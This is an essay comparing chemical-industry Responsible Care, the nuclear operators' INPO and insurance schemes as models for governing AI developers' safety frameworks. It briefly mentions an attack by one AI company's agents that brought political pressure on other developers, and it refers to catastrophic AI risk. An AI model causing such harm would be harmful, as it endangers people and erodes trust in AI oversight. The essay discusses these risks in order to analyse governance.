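In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster also damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had no part in it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry's trade association did so in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

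King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no targets for results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, and in principle it could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

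### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of each size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

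Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members.

The evidence that members did worse is not conclusive. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in members' relative performance was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The gap may also have arisen because members reported their emissions more carefully, or because the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it. King and Lenox have stronger support for saying that they found no sign that membership made companies improve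 faster.

An example with invented figures shows why a programme without sanctions attracts poor performers. Suppose membership is worth 10 units to any company because it calms critics, and keeping the promise costs a clean company 4 units and a dirty one 15. If nobody checks, both gain by joining and doing nothing. If inspectors catch and expel half of the cheats, who then lose the whole benefit, the clean company gains 6 units by keeping its promise and only 5 on average by cheating. The dirty company still gains 5 on average by joining and cheating. To keep it out, the association would need to fine the cheats it catches more than 10 units as well as expelling them.

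The evidence on Responsible Care points more to members neglecting their promises than to dirty companies joining for the label. The trade association required all its existing members to adopt the programme, so they had not joined the association for the label. King and Lenox also found no later rush of dirty companies to join.

AI developers' frameworks have the same weakness when they require procedures but set no measurable standard for the result. Their effects are also harder to check. Chemical plants pollute every year and must report it, so outsiders could discover that the label meant little. AI developers have no comparable public record of near-misses, and even a careless company may never cause a catastrophe. Nearly all the leading developers have published frameworks, so there are few similar companies without one to compare them with.

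### What outside certification changed

Later studies of the programme's early years had more mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

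The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods suggest that members had fewer accidents, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

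A possible reason for the difference is that accidents hurt the company that has them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an average accident at a chemical plant reduced the owner's share price by about 1.4 percent, and that an employee's death reduced it by another 2.6 percent. A company that learns to prevent accidents therefore benefits even if nobody enforces its promise to do so. In Tsoy's market model, AI companies likewise have commercial reasons to prevent ordinary failures.

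From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an outside body. This should have discouraged cheating, but two later studies found no clear effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions at members' plants with those at other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly the one on accidents, which are rare.

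Certification may have achieved little because an auditor can only check whether a company did what it promised. If the code requires a waste-reduction programme, any company that has one passes, however much waste it produces. Auditors of AI developers will have the same difficulty with frameworks that promise only "appropriate" safeguards.

The programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, it is hard to tell what the programme achieved, because companies outside it also cut their emissions during the period King and Lenox studied.

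### What the label was worth

Responsible Care benefited the industry, even though its effect on members' conduct is doubtful. Barnett and King examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was 1.1 percent, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible.

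The improvement came when the accident happened at a member's plant. Barnett and King think this was because members had opened their plants to visitors, explained their precautions and helped one another respond to emergencies, so an accident alarmed investors less. But when an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares fell as much as those of non-members. A company could therefore benefit from investors' calmer reaction without joining.

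A joint promise can therefore benefit the companies that make it whether or not it reduces the danger. If investors and politicians react more calmly to the next AI incident because the developer has published a framework, their calm will not be evidence that the framework reduces the danger.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Unlike at Bhopal, where thousands died, no member of the public was killed, but the accident frightened people so much that regulators approved no new plants for decades. The operators concluded that an accident at any plant could shut down all of them. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the operators' new safety body as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

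That body was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to an account published by the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, the companies oversaw the institute but gave it enough authority to press any of them to change. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected 104 reactors, run by 26 companies, every 24 months. Its teams included experienced staff, on loan from other operators, who knew where to look for problems.

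INPO kept its reports confidential but made sure chief executives knew how their plants compared. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly closed session in which they saw operators ranked from best to worst. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the executives had to attend, and those whose plants performed poorly had to tell the others how they would improve. Confidentiality probably made staff more willing to admit mistakes, and the ranking made those mistakes hard for their bosses to ignore.

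According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some member companies challenged the institute's authority in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then made it stronger. The institute's pressure could get executives replaced or even a plant shut down.

Operators also had a financial reason to improve long before an accident, because a better INPO grade could lower their insurance premiums. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades and insurance rates among the ways it held operators to account. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

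Federal law also gave nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident exhausts a plant's ordinary insurance, the owners of other reactors must contribute what the NRC calls retrospective premiums. If each reactor's owner owed up to $100 million, to take an invented figure, any owner could lose that much through another company's carelessness. Each would then have good reason to want the others inspected.

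King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. An operator that resisted its peers therefore risked being reported to a regulator that could close its plant.

### How much the nuclear record proves

INPO is highly regarded, but there is less evidence about its effect than about Responsible Care's. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in March 2009 that no American commercial reactor had injured a member of the public through radiation in more than 50 years. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed history of the institute and considers it highly successful. But every operator belonged, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, the accident that led to INPO's creation.

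As with AI, a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If about 100 nuclear reactors each had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years, or 3,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 104 reactors would have a serious accident about once every ten years.

Several features of the nuclear case do fit AI. There are only a few leading developers, and an attack by one company's agents has already brought political pressure on the others. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought INPO's model might suit oil companies for similar reasons. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission argued that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. It also thought a government body could never match the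 industry's expertise, which is probably true of AI too.

The main difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. King and Lenox note that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without taking away its customers. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn information of great commercial value. AI developers would therefore need inspectors who work for none of them, and who would know less about the newest methods.

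Nuclear operators also need a licence to run a plant, so a threat to inform the regulator is serious, whereas American AI developers need no licence to train a model. INPO's inspectors could compare a plant with others that had run well for years, but nobody has a proven example of how to operate an AI model that might be catastrophically dangerous.

New companies may worry less than INPO's founders did that an accident at one company would harm them all. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, April 2026) reported that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining INPO. They have no existing reactors to lose if an accident turns the public against the industry. An AI start-up might reason the same way about joining a scheme designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

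### Promises under the threat of a law

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. Segerson and Miceli (1998) analysed the threat of regulation in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* In their model, a regulator offers a polluting company, or a whole industry, a voluntary agreement. If they fail to agree, a legislature may impose a law. The company accepts if

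cost of the promise ≤ chance of the law × cost of complying with it.

Suppose a law would require a company to cut its pollution by 10 tonnes, at a cost of $10 million a tonne. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can choose its own methods and make the same cuts for $8 million a tonne. If the law has a 60 percent chance of passing, the company expects to lose $60 million without an agreement, so it will promise to cut up to 7.5 tonnes. If the chance is only 20 percent, it expects to lose $20 million and will promise at most 2.5 tonnes. It would promise the full 10 tonnes only if the law had at least an 80 percent chance of passing.

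The regulator has a minimum too. If it cares only about the amount of pollution, a 60 percent chance of a 10-tonne cut is worth as much to it as a certain 6-tonne cut, so it should accept any promise between 6 and 7.5 tonnes. At 20 percent, it should accept anything from 2 to 2.5 tonnes. The threat sets this range, and bargaining power determines where in it the two sides settle. A weak promise can therefore be the best that a regulator with little political support can get.

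An AI developer gives up less by promising precautions when a law is likely, because it may have to take the same precautions anyway. The model could also explain why some promises weaken over time. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause after governments had lost interest in strict rules, as expected under the model, though Karnofsky attributes the change mainly to flaws in the policy's design.

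The threat of legislation works only if a weak promise makes a costly law more likely. Current laws that make developers follow their own frameworks don't have this effect, because they require less of a company that promises less. A law that imposed strict default rules on any developer without an adequate framework would come closer to the model.

A single developer also can't negotiate for its whole industry. Suppose its promise would only reduce the chance of the law from 60 to 50 percent, because its rivals have promised nothing. That saves it $10 million in expected costs. If it has to keep the promise whether or not the law passes, it will offer a cut of only 1.25 tonnes, while its rivals benefit from the lower risk of regulation without cutting anything. A regulator would get more by bargaining with all the developers together, although in the United States the developers would need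 to avoid an unlawful agreement among themselves.

### When insurers make companies safer

A law or a promise usually requires a safeguard once risk passes some level, whereas an insurance premium can rise with every increase in measured risk. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover, and an assessor raises the estimated yearly chance of a full claim from 0.9 to 1.1 percent. A fair premium would rise from $90 million to $110 million. Under a ceiling of 1 percent a year, the same revision would force the developer to stop. Assessors should therefore face less pressure under a premium than under a ceiling to keep an estimate just below the threshold, a pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. But a rich developer can pay the premium and carry on, so insurance by itself does not limit the danger.

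Insurance can also make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

Insurers can charge careful clients less, make clients pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. These measures help only if something was already making companies too careless and the insurer can correct it. In Trout's analysis, that is most likely for rare, very large accidents whose victims are not customers. Customers already punish a company whose product often harms them, so insurers can do less to make that company more careful.

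His examples include both successes and failures. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could organise this far more easily than millions of drivers. Studies of environmental damage found that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might do, and that compulsory insurance can help. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information that might be used against them in court.

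Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer has no reason to insure against harm that no court would make it pay for. Insurance cannot restrain people who do harm deliberately, such as terrorists, because they will not buy a policy. An insurer could influence the risk of an AI-assisted attack only if the developer were liable for failing to prevent misuse.

### Losses larger than the company

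Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year. It would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

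Compulsory insurance could change this by making the developer pay for the expected damage in advance. If the premium fell in proportion to the risk, the savings would cover the cost of the safeguard once the developer carried at least $350 billion of cover. With $100 billion of cover, the developer would save only $75 million a year. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

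Trout argues for requiring a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude, rather than imposing a broad requirement for modest cover. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Without competitors, it would not need to underprice the risk to win clients, and it could pay for safety research without rivals getting the benefit. Trout would also forbid developers from insuring themselves through wholly owned subsidiaries. He prefers liability that does not require proof of fault because it leaves lawyers less to dispute.

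A mutual would recreate some of the nuclear operators' dependence on each other, because each developer would help pay for the others' disasters. But it would need to set premiums by each member's risk. If three members paid equal premiums, a developer whose safeguard cut the mutual's expected losses by $30 million would save only $10 million. Nuclear insurers could use INPO's grades to adjust premiums, but an AI mutual would have to produce its own grades.

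### Pricing something that has never happened

An insurer normally sets premiums from past losses, but there have been no AI catastrophes. If the chance of a $10 billion claim could be anything from 0.1 to 10 percent a year, a fair annual premium could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion. Current estimates from experts and risk models are about that imprecise. Even an average premium would make a developer set money aside, but it would not reward better safeguards unless the insurer could tell how much they reduced the risk. Measuring risk that precisely would also make a risk-linked commitment easier to write.

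Insurers also rely on having many clients who are unlikely to suffer losses together. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 percent chance of burning down in a year, an insurer expects 100 fires and will rarely see more than 130. If three AI developers each have a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion claim, the insurer will pay nothing in about 97 percent of years, but a single claim will use up 33 years of premiums. The developers also use similar methods, so one undiscovered flaw could cause claims at all three, which would use up 100 years of premiums.

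Insurers may stop offering cover for a danger they can't price. Barnett and King quote reports from the months after Bhopal that insurers were turning away companies with any chemical operations, even those that posed no hazard to the public. An insurer that refuses everyone gives no company a reason to be safer than its rivals. If AI developers were required to have insurance, a refusal would also stop them from operating, and they would probably ask the government to provide the cover or drop the requirement.

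Governments sometimes cover the largest losses. This keeps insurance available, but a developer that expects taxpayers to pay for losses above a certain amount has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A government could charge the developer for this protection, but it would need the same uncertain risk estimates to set the price.

For the most extreme risks, the insurer couldn't pay the full damages either. An insurer with $100 billion loses no more from a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage than from one that does $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to charge more to cover the larger one. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance could at best discourage smaller accidents that might serve as warnings of such a disaster, and promises or laws would have to address the larger risks.
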